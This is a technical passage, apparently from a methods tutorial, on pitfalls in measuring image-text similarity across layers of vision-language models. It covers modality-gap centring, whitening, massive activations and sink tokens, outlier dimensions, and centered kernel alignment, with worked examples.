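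which is the average cosine among image tokens, plus the average among text tokens, minus twice the average between image and text tokens. *MaLoRA* interprets a smaller gap as closer alignment. However, the gap can shrink even if the two averages stay at right angles. If the tokens of each modality spread out until each average shortens from 0.8 to 0.4, the gap falls from 1.13 to 0.57.

Plotting the cosine between $m_x$ and $m_y$ alongside the similarity curve is an easy way to detect the problem. If both curves rise together while the centred similarity curve stays flat, the rise comes from the means.

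### What each correction keeps and discards

The simplest correction subtracts one joint mean, computed over images and captions together. This works if the two modalities have the same mean, but otherwise it can make the distortion worse. With equal numbers of images and captions, the joint mean lies halfway between $m_x$ and $m_y$, so subtracting it leaves the images and captions each displaced by half the gap, in opposite directions. If the means in the example are at right angles, each half has a squared length of 4.5, and the cosine for matched pairs becomes $(-4.5+0.3)/5.5=-0.76$.

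| Correction | Same mean: matched / mismatched | Orthogonal means: matched / mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Subtract one joint mean | 0.30 / 0.00 | −0.76 / −0.82 |
| Subtract each modality's mean | 0.30 / 0.00 | 0.30 / 0.00 |

For a layer-wise curve, subtracting one mean per modality is usually the better choice. It keeps all the differences among images and among captions, but it removes the gap between the modalities, so the centred curve cannot show whether images and text occupy the same region. It also removes any content that the whole dataset shares. If every photograph shows a dog, subtracting the means removes the part of the vectors that represents "dog", but that part could not have helped to match images with captions.

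A stronger correction also removes the leading principal components, the directions with the most variance. *All-but-the-Top* (2017), by Mu and Viswanath, introduced it for word vectors, where each word has one fixed vector. As *Simple and Effective Dimensionality Reduction for Word Embeddings* (2017) explains, such vectors share a large mean, and most of what remains after subtracting it lies in about eight dimensions. The method subtracts the mean $\mu$, finds the $D$ leading directions $p_1,\dots,p_D$ (each of length 1), and removes each vector's component along them:

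$$\tilde v=(v-\mu)-\sum_{k=1}^{D}\big(p_k\cdot(v-\mu)\big)\,p_k .$$

The justification for removing the leading components is that they seem to encode word frequency, which *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) calls arguably unrelated to meaning. This may not hold for images and captions. If the analysis pools both modalities, the first component may mostly reflect the gap between the image and text means. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, found that this one direction accounted for 94.4–99.9% of the squared distance between those means in CLIP and SigLIP encoders. If the analysis centres each modality first, however, the leading component might separate indoor scenes from outdoor ones. Captions often mention that difference, so removing the component would discard real agreement. The number of components removed, $D$,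 also needs to be fixed in advance, because choosing the value that gives the highest curve would inflate the result.

Whitening subtracts the mean, as centring does, but also rotates the vectors onto their principal components and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. The resulting coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. This discards information about how much the vectors vary in each direction. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.01 becomes 100 times larger, even if it contains only noise. Whitening images and captions separately also rotates them differently, so the first coordinate no longer represents the same direction in both, and the cosine between them is no longer meaningful. Using a single whitening map for both modalities avoids this, but the gap between the modalities would affect that map, so it is best to remove the gap first by centring each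 modality.

*Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (Stankevičius and Lukoševičius, 2025) describes whitening and component removal, and tests post-processing of this kind on sentence vectors from BERT. The post-processing made the vectors better for judging sentence similarity and clustering short texts. But it also improved sentence vectors built from random token vectors, which did almost as well as BERT's on sentence similarity. Two sentences that share words can have similar averages even if the word vectors are random. A high score after heavy post-processing is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the similarity.

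### Estimating the correction on other data

Means, principal components and whitening maps should be estimated from image-caption pairs outside the test set, so that the test pairs don't influence the correction applied to them.

This effect is small for the mean unless there are few pairs. Deviations from a sample mean add up to zero, so subtracting the means of ten test pairs would lower the average cosine of mismatched pairs in the example from 0 to about −0.03. Matched pairs would stay near 0.30, so the difference between them would look about a tenth larger than it is.

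Whitening can fail completely when there are more dimensions than vectors. Suppose we fit one whitening map on all 2,000 vectors from 1,000 images and 1,000 captions in a model of width 4,096. Whitening can make all the vectors equally distant from one another. Every cosine then becomes exactly −1/1,999, so the score can't distinguish matched pairs from mismatched ones.

Sharma and Saxena avoided such problems by splitting each dataset in half. They estimated means and directions on one half and applied them unchanged to the other. In the retrieval tests, they kept all of an image's captions in the same half. *All-but-the-Top* points out that an earlier method for sentence vectors instead used the entire comparison dataset to find the direction to remove.

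The separate data should still be of the same kind as the data being compared. Dhimoïla and colleagues estimated the means for six pairs of encoders on LAION, a large collection of images and captions from the web. Subtracting these means reduced the distance between CLIP's image and text means from 0.72 to 0.01 on LAION, but only from 0.81 to 0.35 on COCO. For a layer-wise curve, the means should therefore be estimated separately for each layer, using other pairs from the same dataset and the same pooling.

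### When removing the gap helps and when it harms

Sharma and Saxena, and separately Dhimoïla and colleagues, tested how removing the gap affects a model's performance. Both studied the final embeddings of contrastive encoders, which are trained to be compared by dot product or cosine. Hidden states in the middle of a VLM aren't trained this way, so the results suggest what can go wrong there but don't measure it.

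Sharma and Saxena compared four operations that other researchers often treat as the same. They tested them on three tasks: classifying images by comparing them with text labels, retrieving the caption for an image or the image for a caption, and searching a mixed collection of images and captions. The table shows the change relative to unmodified embeddings. They scored the mixed search with NDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant items are near the top of the first ten results.

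| Operation | Classification accuracy | Image–text retrieval (mean recall) | Mixed search (NDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each modality's average position along the gap direction | −2.1 points | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete the gap direction | −2.1 points | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Delete the gap direction, then rescale to length 1 | −9.1 points | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract each modality's full mean, then rescale to length 1 | +2.5 points | −0.014 | +0.169 |

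The mixed search improves in every case because its score is near zero without a correction. The score is that low because items of the query's own modality rank ahead of the relevant items of the other modality.

Deleting the gap direction and then rescaling the embeddings causes the largest losses. After the deletion, the embeddings have different lengths, and these lengths help rank the candidates. When Sharma and Saxena restored part of the length information, mean recall rose from 0.707 to 0.844, close to the original 0.851. Cosine similarity always rescales, so using it after deleting the gap direction carries the same risk.

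The classification results also show that content is not exactly orthogonal to the means. Subtracting a fixed offset along the gap direction from every image changed 27% of the predicted classes. This can happen only if the text labels differ along that direction, and the term $m_x\cdot b_j$ in the derivation captures this difference. About 7.8% of the images went from a correct label to a wrong one, and 5.8% went from a wrong label to the correct one.

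Dhimoïla and colleagues found that centring each modality slightly improved performance on average. The share of queries whose correct match ranked first rose by 0.010 on LAION and 0.004 on COCO. Accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs with text labels rose by 0.020. In both studies, centring each modality helped classification and had only a small effect on ordinary retrieval.

Dhimoïla and colleagues also added the same random unit vector to every centred image and text embedding, giving both modalities the same mean. Retrieval scores were lower than with the original embeddings, by 0.062 on LAION and 0.099 on COCO. *Mind the Gap* proposed a similar operation, moving both modalities to the midpoint between their means, which lowered the scores by 0.084 and 0.111 respectively. Images and captions can therefore become harder to match even when their cosine similarity rises and their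 means almost coincide.

Their own method uses a sparse autoencoder to remove the directions that are active for only one modality. They describe it as closing the gap without harming performance. The share of correct matches on LAION did stay at 0.964 in the larger OpenCLIP model, but it fell from 0.882 to 0.760 in the smaller CLIP model. All these comparisons use the autoencoder's reconstructions of the embeddings, which are close but not identical to the originals.

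Images and text can still be told apart after centring, because the two sets of embeddings have the same mean but differently shaped distributions. In CLIP, centring reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing the two modalities from 1.00 to 0.50, which is chance, but a classifier based on the distance from each embedding to its tenth-nearest image still reached 0.99. Sharma and Saxena likewise found that images and text remained separable after centring in 21 of 23 combinations of encoder and dataset.

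## Massive activations and outlier dimensions

In many transformers, one or two of the thousands of coordinates account for most of the length of the mean hidden-state vector. Other extreme values also appear at fixed coordinates, but in only a few tokens. Centring each modality helps with the first kind but does much less for the second, because the mean over all tokens is far from the values in those few.

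### Two kinds of extreme value

An activation is a single number in a hidden state, at one coordinate of one token. Sun, Chen and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer (*Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, 2024). Their main example is LLaMA2-7B, a text-only language model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. On a short text, the four largest of about 40,000 activations had magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. All four were in coordinates 1415 and 2533 of only two tokens, the first token and the first full stop or line break.

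An outlier dimension, by contrast, is a coordinate with large values in most tokens. Sun and colleagues checked whether outlier dimensions coincide with massive activations, using an earlier definition by Tim Dettmers and colleagues. Under that definition, a coordinate is an outlier if its magnitude exceeds 6 in more than 25% of layers and 6% of tokens, in over 90 of 100 texts. The 6% threshold is much looser than "most tokens". Sun and colleagues found 10 such coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations.

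Massive activations appear suddenly. In LLaMA2-7B, they first appear in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30, and then shrink. In LLaMA2-13B, they first appear at layer 4. The tokens that have them vary by model. LLaMA2-13B has them only in the first token, while Mixtral-8x7B also has them in words such as "and" and "of".

Sun and colleagues also changed these values while the model was running. Setting the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero at layer 2 lowered its average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%. Replacing them with their average over 100 texts left the accuracy at 69%. The model therefore needs these values, but only as constants. They carry almost no information about the input text or image, which is a problem for a similarity score because they are the largest numbers in the vector.

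### How much of a cosine one coordinate can supply

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d} c_i(u,v),\qquad c_i(u,v)=\frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, averaged each term $c_i$ over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia to measure each coordinate's share of the anisotropy. All four of their transformers have a width of 768, so if all coordinates contributed equally, each share would be 0.13%.

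| Model and layer | Average cosine of random tokens | Share from the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% |
| XLNet, layer 10 | 0.887 | 99.0% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% |

XLNet's average cosine of 0.98 between unrelated words comes almost entirely from one coordinate of each vector. In layer 12, the final layer, the largest coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

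A large coordinate that is constant pushes every cosine towards 1, but the other coordinates still determine the differences between pairs. If the large coordinate also varies a lot, it determines which pairs look similar. To tell the two cases apart, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the largest coordinate and recomputed every cosine. The new cosines explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones in layer 12 of XLNet and 4.6% in layer 11 of BERT, so the ranking of pairs by similarity had depended on a single coordinate.

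Yet the models make little use of these coordinates. When Timkey and van Schijndel set the dominant coordinates of GPT-2 and XLNet to zero in the last layer, the predicted word probabilities hardly changed. The mismatch between the coordinates' effect on similarity and their effect on predictions was smaller in BERT.

The high cosine similarity between tokens partly overlaps with massive activations. In layers 2–11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the first tokens of two texts have an average cosine similarity above 0.99. But tokens in other positions still average 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa, so excluding first tokens would not have solved the problem.

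Outlier dimensions can also change the shape of a layer-wise curve. In several studies, researchers had found that the cosines between word vectors agree with human judgements of word similarity in the middle layers but hardly at all in the last ones, and concluded that the last layers probably specialise in the training task. When Timkey and van Schijndel rescaled every coordinate to the same mean and spread, the decline largely disappeared, and the cosines in the late layers agreed with human judgements about as well as those in the middle layers, or better. This evidence covers only text, but I think a decline in an image-text curve could have the same cause.

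### Image tokens with the same spikes

Images enter a VLM as ready-made vectors, without full stops or a first word, so they might have escaped all this. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses LLaMA-2 as its language model, they do not. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, noticed that some image tokens receive a great deal of attention whichever word the model is processing, even though their patches have nothing to do with the word. These tokens have massive activations in coordinates 1415 and 2533, the same two as the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS), which opens the text. Kang and colleagues call them visual sink tokens. To find them, they divide the largest value in the known sink coordinates by the root mean square of the whole vector:

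$$\phi(x)=\max_{i\in D_{\text{sink}}}\frac{|x_i|}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j}x_j^2}},\qquad D_{\text{sink}}=\{1415,\,2533\}.$$

An ordinary token has a $\phi$ of around 1. A vector with all its length in one coordinate has a $\phi$ of $\sqrt{4096}=64$. Kang and colleagues count a token as a sink if $\phi$ is at least 20.

Visual sink tokens carry very little information about the image. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, by Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), distinguishes sinks that arise in the CLIP vision encoder from those that arise in the language model. They averaged each image's encoder sinks and compared these averages across 1,000 random images. The cosine similarities were above 0.99. For the tokens that later become sinks in the language model, the similarity was already above 0.95 at the input, so these tokens were nearly interchangeable across images before layer 2 produced any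 spike.

A large enough spike in the same dimension would by itself make two representations look similar. Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2025) prove in *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* that if a number $C$ is added to the same coordinate of any two vectors, their cosine similarity approaches 1 as $C$ grows, whatever the other coordinates contain. If $C$ is added to a different coordinate of each vector, the cosine similarity approaches 0.

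Kim and colleagues also measured the effect in the SigLIP vision encoder, using 64 photographs. Tokens with extreme values had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 across images, compared with 0.26 for normal tokens. They measured vectors inside the feed-forward step rather than hidden states, so the exact values may not carry over to a layer-wise curve.

In vision encoders, extreme values tend to appear in the middle layers, later than in language models. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because a language model has meaningless tokens, such as BOS, from the start, while a vision encoder needs several layers to identify uninformative patches. When they blacked out the backgrounds of photographs, which makes such patches easy to identify, the extreme values appeared earlier and were larger.

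### A worked example

Suppose a token vector has 4,096 coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, which represent its content. The content has a squared length of about 4,096, so its length is about 64. Adding a spike of 500 to one coordinate raises the squared length to about 254,096, of which the spike accounts for 250,000.

If an image token and a text token both have the spike, and their contents have a cosine of $s$, the measured cosine is

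$$\frac{250{,}000+4{,}096\,s}{254{,}096}.$$

This is 0.98 with no common content ($s=0$) and 0.99 with a true similarity of 0.5, so the difference between a matched and a mismatched pair has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.008.

If only one token has the spike, the dot product stays the same but that token's vector is much longer. The measured cosine is $s\times 64/504$, or about 13% of the true similarity $s$, so 0.5 becomes 0.06. The same spike can therefore make unrelated tokens look similar or hide most of the similarity between related ones.

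Averaging over tokens dilutes the spike much more for an image than for a caption. Suppose a caption has 15 tokens and an image has 576, the number that LLaVA-1.5 uses, and one token in each has a spike of 500. After averaging, the spike is about 500/15 ≈ 33 in the caption and 500/576 ≈ 0.9 in the image. By comparison, if the contents of two tokens from the same input have an average cosine of 0.25, the averaged content has a length of about 35 for the caption and 32 for the image.

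A spike of 500 is modest compared with LLaMA2-7B's largest activation, which is over 10,000 times the model's median magnitude. That corresponds to a spike of several thousand in these units, so the table includes a spike of 5,000.

| Vectors compared | Spike of 500 | Spike of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two tokens, spike in both, no common content | 0.98 | 0.9998 |
| Two tokens, spike in one only | 13% of the true similarity | 1.3% |
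| Averages, spike in the caption only | 72% of the true similarity | 10% |
| Averages, spike in the caption and 1 image token, no common content | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Averages, spike in the caption and 10 image tokens, no common content | 0.18 | 0.93 |

With averaged vectors, then, the result depends heavily on how many image tokens are sinks, which can vary between images.

MaxSim is the highest cosine over all pairs of image and text tokens, so this dilution does not occur. A single pair of sink tokens can set it to 0.98, even if the best genuine match between a patch and a word is 0.4. Every image would then score 0.98 with every caption, and the difference between matched and mismatched pairs would vanish. The median over pairs would barely move, because with one sink in the caption and one in the image, only 590 of the 8,640 pairs (about 7%) involve a sink. A large gap between the MaxSim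 and median curves is therefore a reason to look for sinks before attributing the gap to a few well-matched patches.

Punctuation can matter too, because the first full stop also gets massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. If a researcher runs each caption in its own pass, "a dog on a beach." should have two tokens with spikes and "a dog on a beach" only one, so their averages could differ considerably even though they mean the same thing. This follows from what Sun and colleagues found, but they did not test captions. Punctuating all captions alike easily avoids the problem.

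### Steps, plateaus and slopes in a curve

Massive activations appear in one layer, stay nearly constant and disappear near the end, so they should be recognisable in a plot of similarity by layer. If both vectors have them, similarity should jump at the layer where they appear, stay high and drop in the last few layers. If only one vector has them, similarity should fall at that layer and recover at the end.

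Fan and colleagues observed the jump directly in individual tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the cosine between visual sink tokens and BOS rises sharply after the feed-forward step of layer 2, leaving the two with almost the same direction. The tokens most similar to BOS at that point remain among the most similar in later layers. Although BOS is a text token, its high cosine with these image tokens does not mean that the model has matched a patch with a word.

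Fan and colleagues also skipped that feed-forward step for the visual sinks. The sinks no longer aligned with BOS, but the model's average score across a range of benchmarks barely changed, from 52.7 to 52.8. One of the steepest rises in image-text cosine in the network can therefore disappear without lowering the average score.

Judging from the arithmetic, whole curves of averaged image and caption vectors are likely to show the same step where there are many sinks or their spikes are very large. They are unlikely to show it where averaging dilutes the spikes as much as in the fourth row of the table.

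The plateau may also slope. Hidden states usually grow in norm with depth because each layer adds to them, while the spike stays the same size. In the next table, the spike stays at 500 and only the standard deviation of the other coordinates increases.

| Standard deviation of ordinary coordinates | Spike in both tokens, no common content | Spike in one token, true similarity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
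| 1 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Any, after the spike has gone | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The last column is more misleading. The true similarity is 0.5 at every layer, but the measured values rise smoothly with depth and then jump near the output, as if the network were gradually bringing image and text together.

### Long image tokens without spikes

Some very long image tokens have no spike. Krojer and colleagues measured the lengths of image and text tokens in their nine combinations of a frozen language model and a vision encoder. Image tokens were longer in all nine, often by a factor of 10 to 100. In some combinations with Llama3-8B or Qwen2-7B, the longest image tokens had lengths above 100,000.

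For each model, Krojer and colleagues then took the image token with the largest norm and plotted the values of all its coordinates. The values were roughly normally distributed in every model. Their standard deviation was 10–20 in the OLMo-7B models and 1,700–11,000 in the others, but no coordinate was far from the rest. These tokens have large norms because their coordinates are generally large, and cosine similarity ignores the norm. They report no systematic evidence that a few coordinates dominate their cosine similarities.

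This is good evidence against assuming that a long token is a sink. It is weaker evidence that these models have no sinks, because the check covers only the longest token in each model. A token with a spike of 2,600 and otherwise small values has a length of about 2,600, so the check would miss it in a model whose longest image tokens exceed 100,000. In the Llama3 models, the longest tokens occurred at the input, before any layer of the language model could have added a spike.

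The comparison suggests that a spike's effect on cosine similarity depends on its size relative to the rest of the vector. If two vectors each have a norm of 100,000, a shared spike of 2,600 adds less than 0.001 to their cosine. If their other coordinates have a norm of only 40, the same spike accounts for nearly all of the cosine. Results from LLaVA-1.5 therefore may not hold for a VLM whose image tokens have much larger norms.

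In *The Unseen Bias*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) compared lengths in widely used VLMs at the point where the tokens enter the language model.

| Model | Average length of image tokens | Average length of text tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 39.96 | 1.08 | 37 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 56.88 | 0.86 | 66 |
| KimiVL | 4.78 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.58 | 0.80 | 5.7 |

The ratio has no direct effect on the cosine between one image token and one text token, but it affects how much each one changes direction from layer to layer. In most current language models, each layer first rescales a copy of the hidden state to a standard length and computes its update from that copy, so the length of the update does not depend on the length of the hidden state. An update of length 5 at right angles to the hidden state turns an image token of length 40 by 7° and a text token of length 1 by 79°.

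In the models they tested, Li and colleagues found higher cosines between consecutive layers for image tokens than for text tokens. The contrast was larger in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-2.5-VL than in models where image and text tokens differed less in vector length. When they trained LLaVA-style models with an extra layer that shortened the image vectors to the length of the text vectors, image and text tokens changed direction at more similar rates. Ovis 2.5 is an exception. Its image vectors have an average length of 64 and its text vectors 1.38, but both change direction at about the same rate. This may be because Ovis 2.5 builds image tokens from a fixed visual vocabulary, though Li and colleagues did not test this separately.

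Krojer and colleagues found a similar contrast when they compared each token's vector at later layers with its vector at the input. The cosine similarity often fell below 0.4 by layer 4 for text tokens, but often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers for image tokens. In models like these, a change in image-text similarity over the first few layers must come mostly from the text tokens, because the image tokens have barely changed.

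### Corrections and their costs

All the corrections below apply to saved copies of the hidden states. Changing the hidden states while the model runs can break the model, as Sun and colleagues showed by setting four values to zero.

The most direct correction for massive activations is to leave the sink tokens out of the average or out of the token pairs. This appears to do little harm. Fan and colleagues removed both kinds of visual sink from the input of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and its average benchmark score was 52.8, compared with 52.7 before. Kang and colleagues also found that removing visual sinks did not noticeably affect performance. For text, the researcher would drop BOS and any other token with a massive activation. Little is lost if one of these is a full stop. In a model such as Mixtral-8x7B, the excluded tokens could include words, but mostly ones like "and" and "of".

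A token with a $\phi$ of 20 has $20^2/4096$, or about 10%, of its squared length in a single coordinate, so two tokens just below this threshold could still gain almost 0.1 in cosine from that coordinate. Kang and colleagues chose 20 to separate two groups of tokens in a plot of attention, which requires less precision than a similarity score. A threshold of 5 would limit the gain to 0.006 but would exclude more tokens.

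The layer at which the researcher applies the threshold also matters. In LLaMA2-7B, no token would exceed it at layer 1 but several would at layer 2, so the average would cover different tokens at each layer, which could replace the old step with a new one. It is safer to identify the sinks at a middle layer and exclude the same tokens at every layer.

Excluding sinks still leaves some image tokens that lack content. Fan and colleagues describe a larger group of "dead" tokens, which, like sinks, are much the same in every image, but attract little attention. Sinks and dead tokens together make up about 40% of the image tokens. Dead tokens mainly add a constant to the average, so centring the image vectors removes most of their effect.

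Outlier dimensions affect most tokens, so excluding tokens doesn't help. One option is to drop the outlier coordinates, which in LLaMA2-7B would remove 10 of 4,096. This probably loses little content, given how little GPT-2 and XLNet depended on their outlier dimensions, but it needs checking in each model. Dropping coordinates is less suitable for massive activations, because it removes the spike from a sink token but leaves the rest of the vector, which is nearly the same for every image.

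Clipping replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. In the worked example, a limit of 5 would reduce the contribution of a common spike from 0.98 to 0.006 and leave ordinary values almost unchanged. The researcher has to clip before averaging over tokens, because averaging mixes the spike with the other values. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, but it should not be based on a standard deviation that includes the spikes, since they inflate it.

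Standardisation subtracts each coordinate's mean $\mu_i$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Unlike whitening, standardisation does not rotate the vectors, so coordinate 1415 remains coordinate 1415 in both modalities. Timkey and van Schijndel compared standardisation with three other corrections on four sets of human similarity ratings. It was the most successful and improved nearly every layer of every model, except for the early layers of BERT. Subtracting only the mean failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates have a large variance as well as a large mean. Removing the seven leading principal components failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Replacing the values in each vector with their ranks helped in every layer and needs no other data, but it often helped less than standardisation.

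Standardisation is also preferable to centring when caption vectors are averaged over tokens. If one token has a spike of 500 in some coordinate, averaging reduces it to 50 in a caption of 10 tokens and 25 in one of 20. Subtracting the mean of 37.5 leaves +12.5 and −12.5, so the coordinate reflects the length of the caption and is still far larger than the others. Dividing by the standard deviation gives it the same variance as each of the other 4,095 coordinates.

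Standardisation works less well for individual tokens. If 1 token in 576 has the spike, the standard deviation of that coordinate is about 21, and the spike shrinks from 500 to 24. Two sink tokens with no common content would still have a cosine of about 0.12. The coordinate becomes almost constant for all other tokens, which removes any information it held. Excluding the sinks first avoids both problems.

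Like whitening, standardisation amplifies coordinates that contain mostly noise. It should use separate means and standard deviations for images and captions. In LLaVA-1.5, where image tokens enter with about 37 times the norm of text tokens, a joint standard deviation would mostly reflect the images, leaving the captions with tiny values in every coordinate.

The closest test of such corrections across two kinds of input comes from translation. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues, 2023) studied XLM-R, a text model trained on many languages. The task was to find a sentence's translation among about 1,000 candidates by the cosine between averaged vectors from layer 8, the same procedure as matching an image with its caption. Random sentence pairs had an average cosine of 0.92, of which coordinate 588 alone contributed 0.77.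 Removing this coordinate made the best candidate stand out much more clearly from the rest, and setting outlier coordinates to zero improved the model's results on such tasks.

The gain depended on the model. A related model already trained to compare sentences had an average cosine of only 0.35, and spreading its vectors more evenly helped little or not at all. CLIP-like encoders, which learn to compare images with captions, may resemble this related model, while the hidden states of a VLM may be more like those of XLM-R. But XLM-R processes both languages as text from the first layer, so an image-text comparison might gain less.

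Hämmerl and colleagues also found that outlier coordinates differ between layers and sometimes between languages, although the largest appear in all or most of the languages they tested. A list of coordinates from one layer, or from captions alone, may therefore miss outliers in other layers or in images. To check for this, one can average the terms $c_i$ over mismatched image-caption pairs at each layer and plot the largest average next to the similarity curve. If a single coordinate still contributes much of the cosine after the correction, the correction has missed it.

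## Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares images only with images and captions only with captions, so the image and caption vectors don't need to share a coordinate system. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi et al., 2019) adapted CKA from earlier work in machine learning to compare the layers of neural networks.

### From vectors to a score

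The calculation starts with $n$ image-caption pairs and one pooled vector for each image and each caption. The image vectors form the rows of a matrix $X$, with one column per dimension, and the caption vectors form the rows of $Y$ in the same order. Linear CKA, the usual version, then takes four steps.

1. Subtract the mean of each column, so that the image vectors average to zero and the caption vectors do too.
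2. Compute the dot product of every image with every other image, and do the same for the captions. This gives two tables, $K=XX^{\mathsf T}$ and $L=YY^{\mathsf T}$, each with $n$ rows and $n$ columns whatever the widths of the models.
3. Multiply each entry of $K$ by the entry of $L$ in the same position, and add up the products. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes this as reshaping each table into one long vector and taking the dot product of the two.
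4. Divide by the lengths of those two long vectors.

The result is

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}=\frac{\|Y^{\mathsf T}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\mathsf T}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\mathsf T}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The first form is simply the cosine similarity between the two tables. The second has a sum of squares on top, so CKA can't be negative. Those squares come from the covariances between every image coordinate and every caption coordinate.

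For example, three images might have the centred values −1, 0 and 1, and their captions −1, −1 and 2. The products of corresponding entries in the two similarity tables add up to 9, and the tables have lengths 2 and 6, so CKA is 9/12 = 0.75. This equals the square of the correlation between the two lists, which is about 0.87. CKA is always the squared correlation when each image and each caption is represented by a single number.

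Other versions replace the dot product with a different measure of similarity, called a kernel. The most common alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between samples. With a small fraction, only close neighbours contribute much to the score.

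They found that the linear and RBF versions gave similar results in most experiments. However, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared image models with one another and found that linear CKA became stable with 10,000 images, while the RBF version with a narrow bandwidth ($\sigma=0.2$) needed 30,000. The narrow-bandwidth version also depended more on which images were sampled. Many image-text studies use only about a thousand pairs, so a narrow-bandwidth RBF curve from such a study may be quite unreliable.

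### What leaves the score unchanged

| Change to all the vectors of one modality | Image-text cosine | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Add the same vector to each | Changes | Unchanged |
| Rotate them all together | Changes | Unchanged |
| Multiply them all by the same positive number | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Multiply each by its own positive number | Unchanged | Changes |
| Stretch one coordinate | Changes | Changes |

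The property in the first row avoids the problem with mean vectors. A cone shared by all the images can't raise CKA, and the angle between the image cone and the text cone has no effect on it. But this also means CKA can't measure the modality gap. It can equal 1 even when images and captions occupy opposite ends of the space, so a rising CKA curve is not evidence that image tokens are moving towards the text.

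Unlike cosine similarity, linear CKA keeps the differences in length between sample vectors. An image whose vector lies far from the mean has large entries throughout its row and column of the similarity table, so it has more influence on the CKA score.

A score that also ignores the stretching of coordinates, which the next layer of a network could undo, cannot in practice distinguish representations when there are too few samples. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score unaffected by every invertible linear transformation gives the same value for all representations whose width is at least the number of samples, provided that the vectors are linearly independent. With 1,000 captions and a model of width 4,096, such a score would be the same at every layer. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method that finds the most correlated directions in two datasets, has this problem.

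They also tested the scores on a task with a known answer. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starting weights, then used each score to find the layer of one copy most similar to a given layer of another. Linear CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the two versions of CCA 1.4% and 10.6%. In transformers, the other scores did much better, and RBF CKA and one version of CCA slightly outperformed the rest. This is good evidence that CKA can match the layers of similar networks. Images and text have no equivalent test, because nobody knows in advance which image layer should match which text layer.

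### Agreement weighted by variance

Another way to write linear CKA makes its main weakness visible. Principal component analysis splits the variation among the images into uncorrelated directions with variances $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$, and the variation among the captions into directions with variances $\mu_1,\mu_2,\dots$. Let $r_{ij}$ be the correlation, across the $n$ pairs, between the images' positions along image direction $i$ and the captions' positions along caption direction $j$. Then

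$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,r_{ij}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}} .$$

If the strongest image and caption directions both separate indoor from outdoor scenes, $r_{11}$ is close to 1 and receives the largest weight. Finer details usually lie in directions with smaller variances, so agreement about them adds much less to CKA.

Suppose that images and captions each have one direction of variance 100 and 99 directions of variance 1. If only the large direction agrees, CKA is

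$$\frac{100^2}{100^2+99\times1^2}=\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}099}\approx0.99 .$$

If only the 99 small directions agree, it is 99/10,099, or about 0.01. The large direction has only half of the total variance, but it determines 99% of the score because the variances enter as squares. (The example ignores chance correlations, which raise CKA when samples are few.)

The next table keeps the agreement fixed and changes only the variance of the one large direction.

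| Variance of the one direction | CKA if only that direction agrees | CKA if only the other 99 agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

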